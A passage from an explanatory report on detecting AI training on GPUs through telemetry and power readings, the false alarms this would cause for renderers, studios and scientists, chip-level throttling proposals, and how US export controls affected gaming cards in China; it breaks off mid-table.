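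A classifier trained on one consumer card and tested on a data-centre chip often scored below 50 percent, worse than chance. Rahman and Tajdari consider this irrelevant to governance, since a regulator could collect recordings from many chip models. Their argument is good, because a classifier trained on eight of the nine models scored 100 percent on the ninth whenever that was a consumer card. But all nine are NVIDIA chips from 2020 or later, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work on AMD chips such as Frontier's.

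The false-positive rate also depends on who runs the classifier. The classifier outputs the probability that a chip is training, and its operator decides how high that probability must be to raise an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to set a low threshold, which catches more training but also flags more work that isn't training, and a cloud company to set a higher one to avoid bothering its customers. A treaty inspector's false-positive rate could therefore be well above 3.06 percent.

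For practical use, they recommend classifying jobs in two steps. The first classifier separates AI from non-AI work, relying heavily on how much memory and power the job uses. If the job appears to be AI, a second classifier separates training from inference by patterns over time, ignoring absolute levels. This should help identify most games and video exports as non-AI, since they rarely fill a data-centre chip. Rendering a film scene is harder to classify because it can fill a card's memory and keep the card near full power for hours, so it resembles AI work on some of the readings that matter most in the first step. If the first classifier mistakes it for AI work, the second would have to label it training or inference, although neither would be right.

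### What 36 runs can establish

Suppose the classifier made no mistakes at all on the 36 rendering and video runs. This would still not show that its true error rate was zero, because a classifier with a modest error rate can get through 36 runs by luck. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of no errors is (1 − p)³⁶. Statisticians often take as an upper limit the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

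(1 − p)³⁶ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/36) ≈ 0.08.

A classifier that wrongly flagged 8 percent of rendering jobs would have a 1 in 20 chance of a perfect score. The same formula gives the limits for other sample sizes.

| Independent trials without an error | Highest true error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 36 (the rendering and video runs) | 8.0% |
| 65 (the scientific runs) | 4.5% |
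| 185 (all non-AI runs) | 1.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The table includes a row for three trials because the 36 runs are not really independent. Rahman and Tajdari repeated the same workloads on different GPUs. Different parts of their paper put the number of non-AI workloads at 16 or 19, and the only rendering and video examples they name are Blender, FFmpeg (a video conversion tool) and "rendering". If the classifier's mistakes depend mainly on the program, repeating Blender on nine cards adds little information about a different renderer, and the effective sample could be as small as three.

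A related weakness is that the test groups kept the windows of one run together but not the runs of one program, so a classifier tested on one Blender run may have been trained on another. Rahman and Tajdari held out whole workloads in a separate test that used only undisguised work, and average accuracy was 97.6 percent. This is probably the better guide to how well a classifier would handle new software at a studio, though the figure again combines all kinds of work.

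The runs were also short, averaging less than three minutes (65 hours of recording across 1,404 runs). A single film frame can take longer than that to render, so the recordings may show very little of how a renderer's load changes as it finishes a frame, reads the next scene from disk and starts again.

More data of this kind would take little GPU time to collect. A test of 300 different rendering and simulation jobs, at three minutes each, would take 15 hours. If the classifier made no mistakes, the plausible error rate would fall below 1 percent for the kinds of jobs in the sample. Whether even 1 percent would be acceptable depends on how many chips inspectors watch and how often.

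### Measuring current from outside the chip

The readings in Rahman and Tajdari's study come from the chip itself, and an owner who controls the software can report false ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a coil around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200, a successor to the H100. The coil picks up changes in the magnetic field caused by changes in the current. The researchers recorded each job for five seconds, taking about 10 million readings per second.

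Their main dataset has 930 recordings: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work. The AI recordings come from 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. A random forest, tested on models left out of its training data, identified the right class 97 percent of the time. Labelling every recording as training would have been right 54.8 percent of the time.

The classifier scored 0.955 out of 1 on a second measure, which weights the three classes equally regardless of how many recordings each has. That is slightly below its accuracy, which suggests that it did somewhat worse on inference or non-AI work than on training.

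Gargiulo and Kulp also found that the weight update is the easiest part of training to recognise. It draws less current than the two passes and leaves a short dip in the recording. In the earlier example, the update took about 8 milliseconds, far too short to show up in readings taken once per second.

This is promising for people who do no training, because a renderer or a fluid solver never updates any weights. However, the recordings can't show whether dips with other causes would lead the classifier to misclassify a program as training. A simulation might produce such dips if it alternates between heavy arithmetic and short stages of mostly moving data. For example, a molecular dynamics program computes forces and then updates the positions of all the atoms.

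The non-AI recordings cover 25 labels, with ten recordings of each. One label is an idle chip, and the others are single operations repeated in a loop, such as sorting numbers, transposing a matrix, generating random numbers or computing a Fourier transform. Several of these operations, including 16-bit matrix multiplication and convolution, are also building blocks of neural networks. The AI examples, by contrast, are whole language models. A real simulation repeats a sequence of many such operations, which makes it more like a training run than any of the 25 examples.

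Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reused the recordings with a lower sampling rate and slightly different statistics, and got 91 percent accuracy instead of 97. Kimpson then trained one classifier on only the ordinary recordings and another on those plus recordings of disguised training, and applied both to new recordings of a language model reading prompts. The first classifier labelled 2.4 percent of this inference as training, and the second labelled 100 percent of it as training.

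That supports the explanation suggested above for Rahman and Tajdari's conflicting figures. It should also concern non-AI users, because regulators will want classifiers that catch people who hide their training, and changing a classifier to do this can make it misclassify honest work much more often. Kimpson saw this increase on inference, but nobody knows how large it would be for rendering.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

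The main experiment in Kimpson's November 2026 study needs no examples of training. Inspectors record the jobs that an operator has declared, then look for anything that differs from the recordings. The idea comes from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They doubted that inspectors could classify a determined state's chips from power readings alone, but thought that temporary access to the state's code might make this possible, because inspectors would then have correctly labelled recordings from the chips they were monitoring.

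Kimpson tested such a declared-work check on one H200 with a similar coil, using 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work consisted of one small language model generating text, the same model reading prompts, and the chip sitting idle. Kimpson trained an algorithm called an isolation forest on these activities. It repeatedly splits the recorded time windows at random values of randomly chosen statistics. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate from the rest, so they get higher scores.

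Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5 percent of windows exceeded in further recordings of declared work. The alarm goes off only when three out of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

On the test day, the check caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training that Kimpson scored, usually within about three seconds. It raised no alarms during 28 minutes of declared text generation and one during more than eight hours of idling. The text generation test was too short to show that false alarms are rare. By the same reasoning as for the 36 rendering runs, its result is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms per hour.

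Kimpson also ran 57 minutes of undeclared non-AI work: large matrix multiplications, operations limited by memory speed, and artificial loads with a regular rhythm. The check was in alarm for 99.8 percent of that time. A classifier trained on the same chip raised no alarms, but this was an easy test because the classifier had learned from earlier examples of the same kinds of non-AI work.

The check tests whether the chip is doing something that its operator declared. The matrix multiplications were undeclared, so the alarm was correct. As a test of whether the chip was training a network, the check would have been wrong for almost an hour, while the classifier was right. The score does not show how an undeclared job differs from the declared ones. Training and non-AI work both scored between 0.66 and 0.71, above the threshold of 0.629, so inspectors could not tell from the alarm which had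 caused it.

Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to make enquiries but does not mean that the operator has broken the agreement. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a mistake or a necessary change of plan. Non-AI users would be much better off if an alarm led to enquiries than if it stopped the chip automatically, though they would still have to provide the explanation.

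### Users whose jobs change daily

How often they would have to do so depends on how much their work varies. A company that answers questions with the same language model all year could declare it once. A university machine runs whatever its researchers have written that week, and a film studio may simulate smoke one day, render a forest the next and then install a new version of its renderer.

Small differences can cause an alarm. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the check flagged 100 percent of prompt reading, although the chip was running the same language model it used to generate text. When the reference contained only text generation, the check flagged 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. A scientific program can vary in a similar way, as the particle-physics simulation MILC did when its input grew.

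The same kind of work can look different from one day to the next. In a side experiment, Kimpson built a small reference from each of three text-generation runs recorded on different days, using ten five-second windows spread over about four minutes. On average, a reference flagged 29 percent of the text generation from the other days, compared with 11 percent of the rest of its own run. These references were much smaller than the main one and used a different rule for the threshold, so the 29 percent can't be used to predict how a full system would perform. The main reference, which drew on several days, flagged only 0.6 percent of text generation on the test day. Inspectors would therefore need to return on several days to record a job properly.

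The work this would take can be estimated. Kimpson's reference runs lasted about a quarter of an hour each. If a university machine runs 200 programs and inspectors record each one on three different days, they need

200 × 3 × 0.25 = 150 hours

of recordings, or almost four working weeks for one inspector. That is manageable if it happens once. But Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to review the code again whenever the readings deviate or the usual workloads change significantly, and at a university the second condition might always apply.

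The operator could declare only the most common programs. Copos and Peisert cite earlier research in which 10 to 50 applications accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the work at many supercomputing centres. Declaring those would be fairly easy, but undeclared programs would still take up 20 to 40 percent of the machine's time, and the check could be raising an alarm for most of that time.

Another option is to declare broad categories, such as "any scene in this renderer", and record many examples of each. This would suit a render farm that uses one program all year. But a broader reference accepts more kinds of behaviour, and the scores of declared windows in Kimpson's check, which ranged from 0.39 to 0.68, already overlapped slightly with those of undeclared work. Kimpson did not test how well the check works as the list of declared jobs grows.

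Inspectors could also combine the two methods. If the declared-work check raised an alarm but a classifier found no sign of AI, they could give the case low priority and ask the studio about it at the next visit. This would spare most non-AI users an urgent inspection, as long as the classifier had been trained on similar work. Kimpson's results for undeclared non-AI work are consistent with this approach, though they come from less than an hour of artificial jobs on one chip.

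### The privacy case for readings that ignore content

Inspectors can find out for certain what a chip is doing by reading the program and its data. Many non-AI users would object to this at least as strongly as AI companies would. A film studio's scene files show an unreleased film, and a drug company's simulations show which molecules it is working on. The draft agreement allows inspectors to rerun declared jobs, and they would need these files to do it. Scher and Thiergart note that both sides would have to trust the computers used for the reruns, which they say would be difficult to achieve.

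Telemetry avoids much of the problem, because power, temperature and memory use are the same kinds of measurements whatever film a renderer is working on. Rahman and Tajdari say one of the main advantages of their method is that it can detect training without access to the weights, the training data or the program. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, likewise say that monitoring must not leak a model's design, its training data or an application's logic.

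For non-AI users, the strongest argument for classifiers is that they don't require users to reveal the work itself. A studio that could otherwise show it wasn't running AI only by showing its films would probably prefer a method that makes occasional mistakes. But sensor readings can still reveal a lot about a user's work. Tang and colleagues could usually tell from seven slow sensors which of 26 networks a job was training, and Copos and Peisert could recognise some programs from the current drawn by a whole rack. Anyone with a studio's telemetry might therefore learn which software it uses, when a production is behind schedule and when its machines are idle.

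Faster measurements can reveal more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp mention earlier research that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical signals, and even text that users had typed. Their classifier doesn't need so much detail. When they reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 38,000 readings per second, accuracy fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 percent. An agreement could set a maximum sampling rate and require inspectors to delete the raw recordings once they have calculated the statistics.

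The declared-work check is less private than a classifier because operators must name their jobs and let inspectors watch them run. In return, operators get few alarms if they run only what they declared. A laboratory with stable software and nothing to hide might well accept that, but a studio with new scenes every day would give up more privacy and still get more alarms.

There is also a choice between privacy and trust. Monfared and colleagues point out that current GPUs, including the H100, have no usage counters that an outsider can rely on, since someone who controls the host computer can reset or forge them. Rahman and Tajdari's method would therefore need new hardware protections to stop the owner from altering the readings on the chip or on their way to the inspector. A coil around the power cable needs no such changes, but the inspector has to enter the building, install it and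 make sure nobody tampers with it. Gargiulo and Kulp think this would probably require continuous on-site monitoring. The owner of a small render farm may find an inspector's equipment on every card more of a burden than revealing a little information.

### Real programs, mixed work, shared chips and large clusters

The table compares the experiments by how much non-AI work they included.

| Study | Hardware | Non-AI work | Main result |
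|---|---|---|---|
| Copos and Peisert | Rack of 36 computers without GPUs | 12 scientific test programs | From near failure to perfect, depending on the program |
| Tang and colleagues | V100s | None | 93% accuracy over 26 networks |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine NVIDIA models, up to 8 GPUs | 185 runs, 36 of them rendering or video | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 250 recordings of 25 simple states or operations | 97% accuracy over three classes |
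| Kimpson, classifier | One H200 | 57 minutes on the test day | No alarms on non-AI work |
| Kimpson, declared-work check | One H200 | The same 57 minutes | In alarm 99.8% of the time |

The 2026 studies provide good evidence that training leaves a recognisable trace on a single chip or a small server, and that simple non-AI jobs usually do not. They provide much less evidence about the programs that studios and laboratories use. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that real data centres run a wider variety of applications than they tested. Apart from Blender and FFmpeg, the non-AI work they name consists mostly of basic calculations, such as Fourier transforms and simulations of bodies attracting one another. None of the three studies appears to include a game engine, a climate model or a commercial fluid solver.

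The recordings also include no mixed work. Each has a single label, such as training or non-AI, so a simulation that trains a network for a few minutes per hour has no correct label. Molecular dynamics with a learned force field would be a particularly useful test because it often repeats forward and backward passes with fixed weights. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the weight update distinguishes training, so their coil might well classify such a simulation correctly, while a method that relied on the rhythm of the passes might misclassify it.

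Simulated data from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* point in that direction. The study uses a hypothetical meter on a whole facility's power supply to look for cycles that repeat between 0.3 and 1.7 times per second. One of the simulated jobs computes how each weight should change but never changes any. All three of the study's classifiers labelled at least 97 percent of this job's recordings as training. A real force-field simulation might run too fast to be labelled this way. The one in the previous section took 16 steps per second, far above the meter's range, but a simulation with many more atoms would be slower and could fall within it.

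Cloud companies and universities often divide one data-centre GPU among several users, and Monfared and colleagues note that this makes it harder to attribute activity to any one of them. If one student renders an animation while another trains a small network on the same chip, an outside probe records the sum of the two. Copos and Peisert's combined recordings suggest that this would make false identifications more common, though the rack they measured is only distantly comparable to a shared chip. Even when an alarm correctly identifies training on the chip, inspectors could suspect the wrong student.

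The gap is widest for large clusters. None of the 2026 experiments with real hardware used more than eight GPUs, while some climate simulations use tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect training on many chips to be easier to detect because the chips must exchange so much data, and their results on eight-GPU servers support this. But chips that share a large simulation also exchange data, so evidence that classifiers get better at detecting training as clusters grow doesn't show that they will misclassify climate models less often.

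*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* is the only one of these studies to address whole facilities, and all its facility recordings come from a mathematical model. One of its test jobs was a non-AI calculation with a cycle like that of training, and the classifiers labelled every recording of it as training. The study constructed this job by smoothing the transitions in its model of training, so the result does not show how many real simulations have such a cycle. But a better algorithm would not solve the problem, because no analysis of power traces can separate two jobs that produce the same trace. Inspectors would need another measurement, such as network traffic or readings from individual chips.

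The study also found that the chip itself can produce false cycles. On a real A100, the power-management circuit added a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second whenever the load varied, whatever the program was doing. This should matter less in a large facility, because the rhythms from different cards are not synchronised and partly cancel out. An inspector checking a few cards in a studio would have to measure the effect and allow for it.

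Much of the data for a better test may already exist. Perlmutter, the supercomputer in California whose jobs Cankur and colleagues analysed, can record the activity of every GPU in every job. Researchers would still have to ask its users which jobs were simulations, which were training and which were both. With those labels, they could measure false positives on thousands of real programs, including some that run on many linked chips. They would need other partners to test rendering, since few studios use a national laboratory's supercomputer.

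## Chips designed to slow one kind of work and spare the rest

If gaming cards were poor at AI by design, nobody would need to check what their owners ran on them. A chip designer could leave out something that AI needs and games don't, or make the card detect AI work and slow it down. Researchers have explored the effects of cutting back parts of a chip, mostly in simulation. NVIDIA tried the second approach on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, when it sold gaming cards that detected mining and slowed it down.

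### Rules about a chip's architecture

American export controls score chips as the draft agreement does, by multiplying peak speed by the number of bits in each input. They also limit performance density, which Del Sozzo et al. define as that score divided by the chip's area. Scher and Thiergart note that the rules also consider whether the maker markets the chip for data centres. This marketing test leaves a gap because, according to the think-tank report *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* from IAPS, some American gaming GPUs suit certain compute-intensive work but are largely exempt, so buyers could use them in place of data-centre chips.

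Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, argue that regulators could classify chips by architectural features instead of marketing. They say the right limits could lead to gaming chips that are inherently poor at AI.

They argue, in part, that the existing limits only loosely constrain AI performance. They searched through chip designs that comply with the rules, and the best designs read prompts 4 percent faster and generated text 27 percent faster than a restricted chip. The difference makes sense because text generation is memory-bound, so a limit on peak arithmetic does little to slow it.

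The rules also raise costs for reasons unrelated to AI. In the talk *Designing Computer Systems under Sanctions and Sustainability*, Ning (2025) said that they make chips more expensive to manufacture. The density limit is one likely reason. To escape control, a data-centre chip with a score of 2,000 must keep its density, which is its score divided by its area, below 3.2. It therefore needs an area of more than 2,000 ÷ 3.2 = 625 square millimetres. An engineer who could fit the same circuits into 300 square millimetres would have to use over twice as much silicon without making the chip any faster by the rule's measure.

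Ning and Wentzlaff report that combining peak speed with architectural limits gave "up to 42.4x narrower distributions" of performance than peak speed alone. Suppose, for example, that several designs all have a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second, but their memory bandwidth ranges from 0.5 to 4 terabytes per second. A chatbot generating text for one user performs about one operation per byte, so by the roofline formula these designs reach between 0.5 and 4 trillion operations per second, a range of 3.5 trillion. If a rule also holds bandwidth between 0.5 and 0.6 terabytes per second, the range shrinks to 0.1 trillion, which is 35 times narrower.

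A narrower range helps other users because a regulator who can predict AI performance only roughly has to set a strict limit, which also catches designs that are bad at AI. But the 42.4 is a best case, and it measures how predictable performance becomes, not how slow AI would be on a gaming chip or how much speed games would keep. The study's AI work is inference with language models. Training is mostly compute-bound, so peak speed already predicts its performance fairly well, and extra limits may improve the prediction less.

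### Limits on a chip's internal memory

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), to which Wentzlaff also contributed, did test other programs. It simulated an NVIDIA A100 running language models and restricted the chip's L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all its cores share, and its "shared memory", a small scratchpad inside each core. The table shows how much speed is lost when a resource falls to one-eighth of normal, or when the delay rises eightfold.

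| Limit | Loss when reading prompts | Loss when generating text | Effect on six non-AI programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller cache | 80% | 3% | Much smaller than on the targeted AI work |
| Longer cache delay | 3% | 80% | Much smaller |
| Lower cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% | Much smaller |
| Fewer scratchpad accesses at once | 63% | 17% | Mostly smaller, with one exception |

The six programs came from CUDA Samples, NVIDIA's collection of short example programs, and covered scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. Ma and Forzani also tried switching off some of the chip's cores, which slowed nearly every program. They argue for restricting memory instead, on the grounds that it does less harm to other users.

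FDTD3d was the one exception among the six. It updates a three-dimensional grid in the same way as many climate models and fluid solvers, so the exception is more worrying than it sounds, at least for scientists.

The default settings of an example program may also hide losses that appear in larger jobs. Suppose the heat solver from the roofline example works through a block of 500 × 500 × 500 cells, one layer at a time. Each layer takes 2 megabytes at 64-bit precision. To update a layer, the chip needs that layer and its two neighbours, or 6 megabytes in total. An A100's cache holds 40 megabytes, so a layer can stay there until the chip has used it three times. A cache one-eighth that size holds 5 megabytes, so the chip may have to fetch every layer from main memory three times. It would then move 32 bytes per cell instead of 16, and the solver would run at half speed.

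A good programmer can avoid this by dividing each layer into small tiles and keeping them in the scratchpads. That may be why FDTD3d ran well under the cache limits but slowed down when Ma and Forzani restricted the scratchpads. At the other extreme, a climate model with dozens of quantities per cell may overflow even the full cache, so shrinking the cache would slow it less.

Ma and Forzani did not test training, but its large matrix multiplications resemble those for reading a prompt, so the limits on cache size, cache bandwidth and scratchpads would probably slow it too. However, the slowdown depends on the size of the matrices, whatever they represent. When Ma and Forzani enlarged one dimension of a multiplication from 128 to 4,096, it became sensitive to cache size and bandwidth instead of cache delay. The change came somewhere between 512 and 1,024. A quantum chemistry program that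 multiplies matrices of the same size and precision as a language model's could slow down just as much.

The proposed limits would stay off until an outside authority sent a cryptographically signed command or a detector on the chip turned them on. The new setting takes effect in one clock cycle, and performance settles within 80,000 cycles, or about 57 microseconds on an A100. This would suit a rendering studio much better than a permanently slow chip, but the studio would again depend on the classifier or inspector that decides when to slow the chip not mistaking its work for AI. On a chip with several users, a cache limit affects everyone, while a scratchpad limit can apply to only some of the cores, so a university could slow one student's training run without delaying another's animation.

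None of this exists in a product. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 mechanisms for controlling AI through hardware and ranked enforcement built into the chip among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that a related mechanism, which counts a chip's operations, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to be present in enough chips. If the same timetable applied here, a limit would take five and a half to eight years in total.

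### NVIDIA's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

On the web page *Research & Personal Interests*, Haiyue Ma, the first author of the throttling study, mentions export controls and competition for scarce hardware, along with safety, as reasons to separate chips by purpose. Scarcity was NVIDIA's reason in 2021, when gamers struggled to buy graphics cards because cryptocurrency miners wanted them too.

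Most of those miners were after Ethereum. A miner's card tried one number after another, putting each through a fixed scrambling function, until the result met a target and earned a payment. Each attempt read 64 pieces of 128 bytes from unpredictable places in a table of more than 4 gigabytes, for a total of 8,192 bytes. NVIDIA's RTX 3060 can read 360 gigabytes per second, which allows

360 × 10⁹ ÷ 8,192 ≈ 44 million attempts per second.

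When NVIDIA launched the RTX 3060 in February 2021, it included a limiter designed to detect characteristic features of Ethereum's algorithm and cut mining speed by about half. Giving the card less memory bandwidth could also have slowed mining, but games need bandwidth too. In May, NVIDIA extended the limiter to new versions of its more powerful gaming cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate". It also sold a separate line of cards for miners, without display outputs.

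NVIDIA said that games would not be affected, and no slowdown in games, rendering or scientific software became widely known. Because so many people used the cards, this is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a systematic test, since a scientist whose program ran 10 percent slower might never have suspected the limiter. The clear losers were owners who played games in the evening and mined cryptocurrency overnight to help pay for the card.

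Miners got around the limiter on the first card within about a month. On the later cards, they reached about 70 percent of full speed by August 2021 and full speed by May 2022. The limiter lost its purpose when Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and NVIDIA removed it from its drivers the following month.

### Why training is a harder target

The mining limiter is the best evidence that a company can sell consumers a card that slows one kind of work without obvious harm to the rest. But Ethereum mining was an unusually easy target. Every miner had to compute exactly the same function, because the network rejected any other answer, and few other programs spend hours making unpredictable reads from a huge table and scrambling the results.

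No single function identifies AI training. Developers choose the network's design, batch size, numerical precision and order of calculations, and they often change these for ordinary reasons. DLSS, denoising and materials science also use the matrix multiplications central to training. A training limiter would therefore need something like the workload classifiers, and it would have to slow the chip whenever it classified a workload as training.

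Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent. If a limiter halved the chip's speed at each false positive, work other than training would take only about 1.6 percent longer on average, which most people would not notice. But a renderer that the classifier always mistook for training would take twice as long on every frame, and its users would have no inspector to report the error to.

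Halving the speed is also a weak restriction on training, though it was enough for NVIDIA, which only wanted to make mining less profitable. Under the draft agreement, an unmonitored owner of 16 H100s needs 73 days to reach the limit for further training of older models, and a limiter that halved their speed would extend this to 146 days. A much deeper cut would deter more developers, but it would do more damage each time the limiter mistook other work for training.

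Old hardware would remain a problem for either approach. The RTX 3060 was still the second most common card in Steam's survey of November 2026, almost six years after its launch. A limit that applied only to new chips would leave many unrestricted cards in use for at least that long, and a regulator would have to tolerate them or take them from their owners.

### Who would lose speed on a gaming-only chip

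A permanent limit removes the need to recognise training, but it slows every program that needs the missing resource. Removing tensor cores, which seem the obvious target, would slow training much less on an RTX 5090 than on an H100. The H100's tensor cores are more than seven times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as its ordinary units. The RTX 5090's are only about twice as fast by NVIDIA's specifications, if the totals are kept at 32 bits, so the card could still train at roughly half its former speed without them. To slow it much further, the designer would have to cut the ordinary units, which do most of the computing in games and rendering.

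Slower links between chips would spare most non-AI users, but not those who run large climate and fluid simulations. In the earlier training example, replacing 400-gigabit links with 25-gigabit links would make each step take 7.4 times as long, 1.39 seconds instead of about 0.19. For the simple solver with 500 × 500 × 500 cells per chip, each step would take 5.3 times as long, 4.44 milliseconds instead of 0.84. Both estimates assume that the chips do not calculate while they communicate.

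So the solver would slow down nearly as much as the training run, and its users would have fewer ways to adapt. AI developers can let each chip take many training steps before it exchanges updates with the others, though this usually makes training less efficient. A solver that skipped exchanges this way would give a wrong answer.

The table covers other possible limits, using the same reasoning. Its entries are inferred from how each kind of work uses a chip, not measured.

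| Limit | AI work it mainly slows | Other work likely to lose | Other work largely spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tensor cores | Training, reading prompts | DLSS, neural denoising, emulated 64-bit science | Conventional rendering, most molecular dynamics |
| Less memory | Large models | Film scenes, large simulation grids | Most protein simulations, video export |
| Lower memory bandwidth | Generating text | Fluid and climate solvers, many games | Molecular dynamics with small proteins |
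| Smaller cache | Training, reading prompts | Matrix-heavy chemistry, some grid solvers | Video export on separate circuits |
| Longer cache delay | Generating text | Path tracing | Programs with plenty to calculate while they wait |
| Slower links between chips | Training on many chips | Fluid and climate simulations on many chips | Games, video, rendering, most molecular dynamics |

Path tracing is in the fifth row because its main delay already comes from waiting for each piece of data. Ma and Forzani's six programs included graphics, but a short example program poorly represents a film renderer working on a scene of many gigabytes.

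Among scientists, molecular dynamics groups would probably do best with these chips. They would do much worse if they replaced their conventional force fields with neural networks, because a chip that runs AI poorly would run those networks poorly too.

Fluid dynamics groups and film studios would have more reason to buy unrestricted chips. Many small studios now render on gaming cards because the cards are cheap. If gaming cards lost the memory that large scenes need, those studios would have to move to more expensive hardware, which a regulator would count as AI chips.

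## Case reports from restrictions already in force

The United States has restricted exports of fast chips to China since October 2022 to hinder military AI and weapons simulation. The rules are based on a chip's speed, marketing and destination, so they have also affected people in China who play games, render films or run simulations. These controls and a clause in NVIDIA's software licence are the closest thing so far to a real trial of a hardware threshold.

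### How the rules reached a gaming card

Like the draft agreement, the export rules score a chip by its peak speed times the number of bits in each input. They take the best result over all the number formats the chip supports. In 2022, a chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. The GeForce RTX 4090, then NVIDIA's fastest gaming card, scores

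660.6 × 8 ≈ 5,285

in its 8-bit mode. But its connection carries only about 64 gigabytes per second, so the first version of the rule did not apply to it.

NVIDIA then designed data-centre chips for China with slower links, which were still nearly as good for training AI. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped link speed from the test. The RTX 4090 was already over the remaining limit of 4,800, so it became a controlled chip.

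The bureau also wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying larger numbers of weaker data-centre chips. Researchers at CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explain that lowering the limit to 1,600 would have caught gaming chips that the government did not want to control. The bureau therefore added tests for a chip's density, meaning its score per square millimetre, and for whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. A data-centre chip needs a full licence if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92. Some weaker data-centre chips need only advance notice. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are free of these controls if they score below 4,800.

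The table applies both sets of limits to four gaming cards that were on sale at the time, with scores calculated from NVIDIA's specifications.

| Card | Score | Score per mm² | As a data-centre chip | As a gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | Full licence | Advance notice |
| RTX 4080 | 3,120 | 8.2 | Full licence | No restriction |
| RTX 4070 | 1,864 | 6.3 | Full licence | No restriction |
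| RTX 4060 | 968 | 6.1 | No restriction | No restriction |

Without the relief for gaming chips, the rule would thus have covered a mid-range card like the RTX 4070. The bureau said it wanted to avoid controlling more and more of these chips as technology improved, but it set a fixed limit of 4,800, and gaming cards keep getting faster. The RTX 5080, which replaced the RTX 4080, scores about 3,600. If the next two replacements each raise the score by the same proportion, NVIDIA's second-best gaming card would reach the limit.

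Relief based on marketing is also easy to criticise because it depends partly on what a company says about its product. IAPS still recommended keeping it for the time being, because nobody had proposed a technical definition that chip designers could not get around. Researchers have since suggested limits based on a chip's architecture (see the previous section).

### Advance notice for the RTX 4090

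A gaming chip rated above 4,800 goes through a lighter procedure called Notified Advanced Computing. An exporter with a written purchase order notifies the bureau, which has 25 days to consult other agencies and object. One notice can cover repeated shipments under the same order. The exporter may not supply military users. CSET calls the procedure an expedited licence and says the government did not explain how it would judge the requests.

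Legally, the RTX 4090 was not banned in China, but the procedure left the decision to officials and exporters. A player in Shanghai who wanted one card had no way to show that it was for games.

The same rule let some AI companies buy RTX 4090s without a licence. CSET's examples are a subsidiary of the search company Baidu in Vietnam and a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in the United Kingdom. For gaming cards, the destination mattered much more than the buyer or the work, so the rule restricted many people who posed no risk and missed some buyers who might have posed one.

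Even specialists had trouble working out whether the restrictions covered the RTX 4090. NVIDIA listed the card among the affected products in October 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips, Products* (2023). The government then brought forward the date the restrictions would start for several data-centre chips, and NVIDIA's notice to investors about that change did not mention the RTX 4090. TechSpot's *Nvidia RTX 4090 looks to have escaped China ban* took this as a sign that the card might be exempt. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* reported that later guidance from the Commerce Department suggested otherwise.

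### Prices and availability in China

Law (2023) reported in *NVIDIA Rushing RTX 4090 Shipments To China Before US Export Ban* that NVIDIA was hurrying to deliver its remaining cards before the rule took effect on 17 November. Press reports from those weeks also described Chinese sellers asking well above the official price of 12,999 yuan. But asking prices during a rush are a poor measure of what people paid, and they don't show how many players or artists went without a card.

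IAPS cites reports that Chinese workshops were adding memory to gaming cards or rebuilding them to fit in servers, and that resellers were stockpiling the cards. Players and small studios were therefore competing for the last shipments with buyers who wanted the cards for AI. Prices also rose outside China that autumn, and the rule's effect is hard to separate from the effects of ordinary shortages and worldwide demand for AI chips.

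IAPS's much larger numbers are forecasts. Using simulated scenarios, it estimates that a determined Chinese buyer could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. The estimate supports an argument for tighter rules in future but doesn't show what the 2023 rule did.

### Reduced versions for China

What buyers lost in performance is easier to establish, because NVIDIA published specifications for the chips it sold in China instead. The first gaming version, the RTX 4090D, has 114 of the RTX 4090's 128 processor blocks switched on. At the same clock speed, that gives a score of

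5,285 × 114 ÷ 128 ≈ 4,707,

which is just under the limit. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* confirms that this is why NVIDIA could sell it there.

A renderer that keeps every core busy would take 11.2 minutes on the RTX 4090D for a frame that takes 10 minutes on the original RTX 4090. Most games would lose less, since their speed also depends on memory and the main processor. Reviewers at launch found a difference of about 5 percent. NVIDIA set the same official price of 12,999 yuan for both cards, so a Chinese studio got about 11 percent less rendering speed for the same money.

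Later versions divided the losses differently. The table includes the H800, a data-centre chip that NVIDIA designed for China under the 2022 rule.

| Version for China | Original | Main reduction |
|---|---|---|
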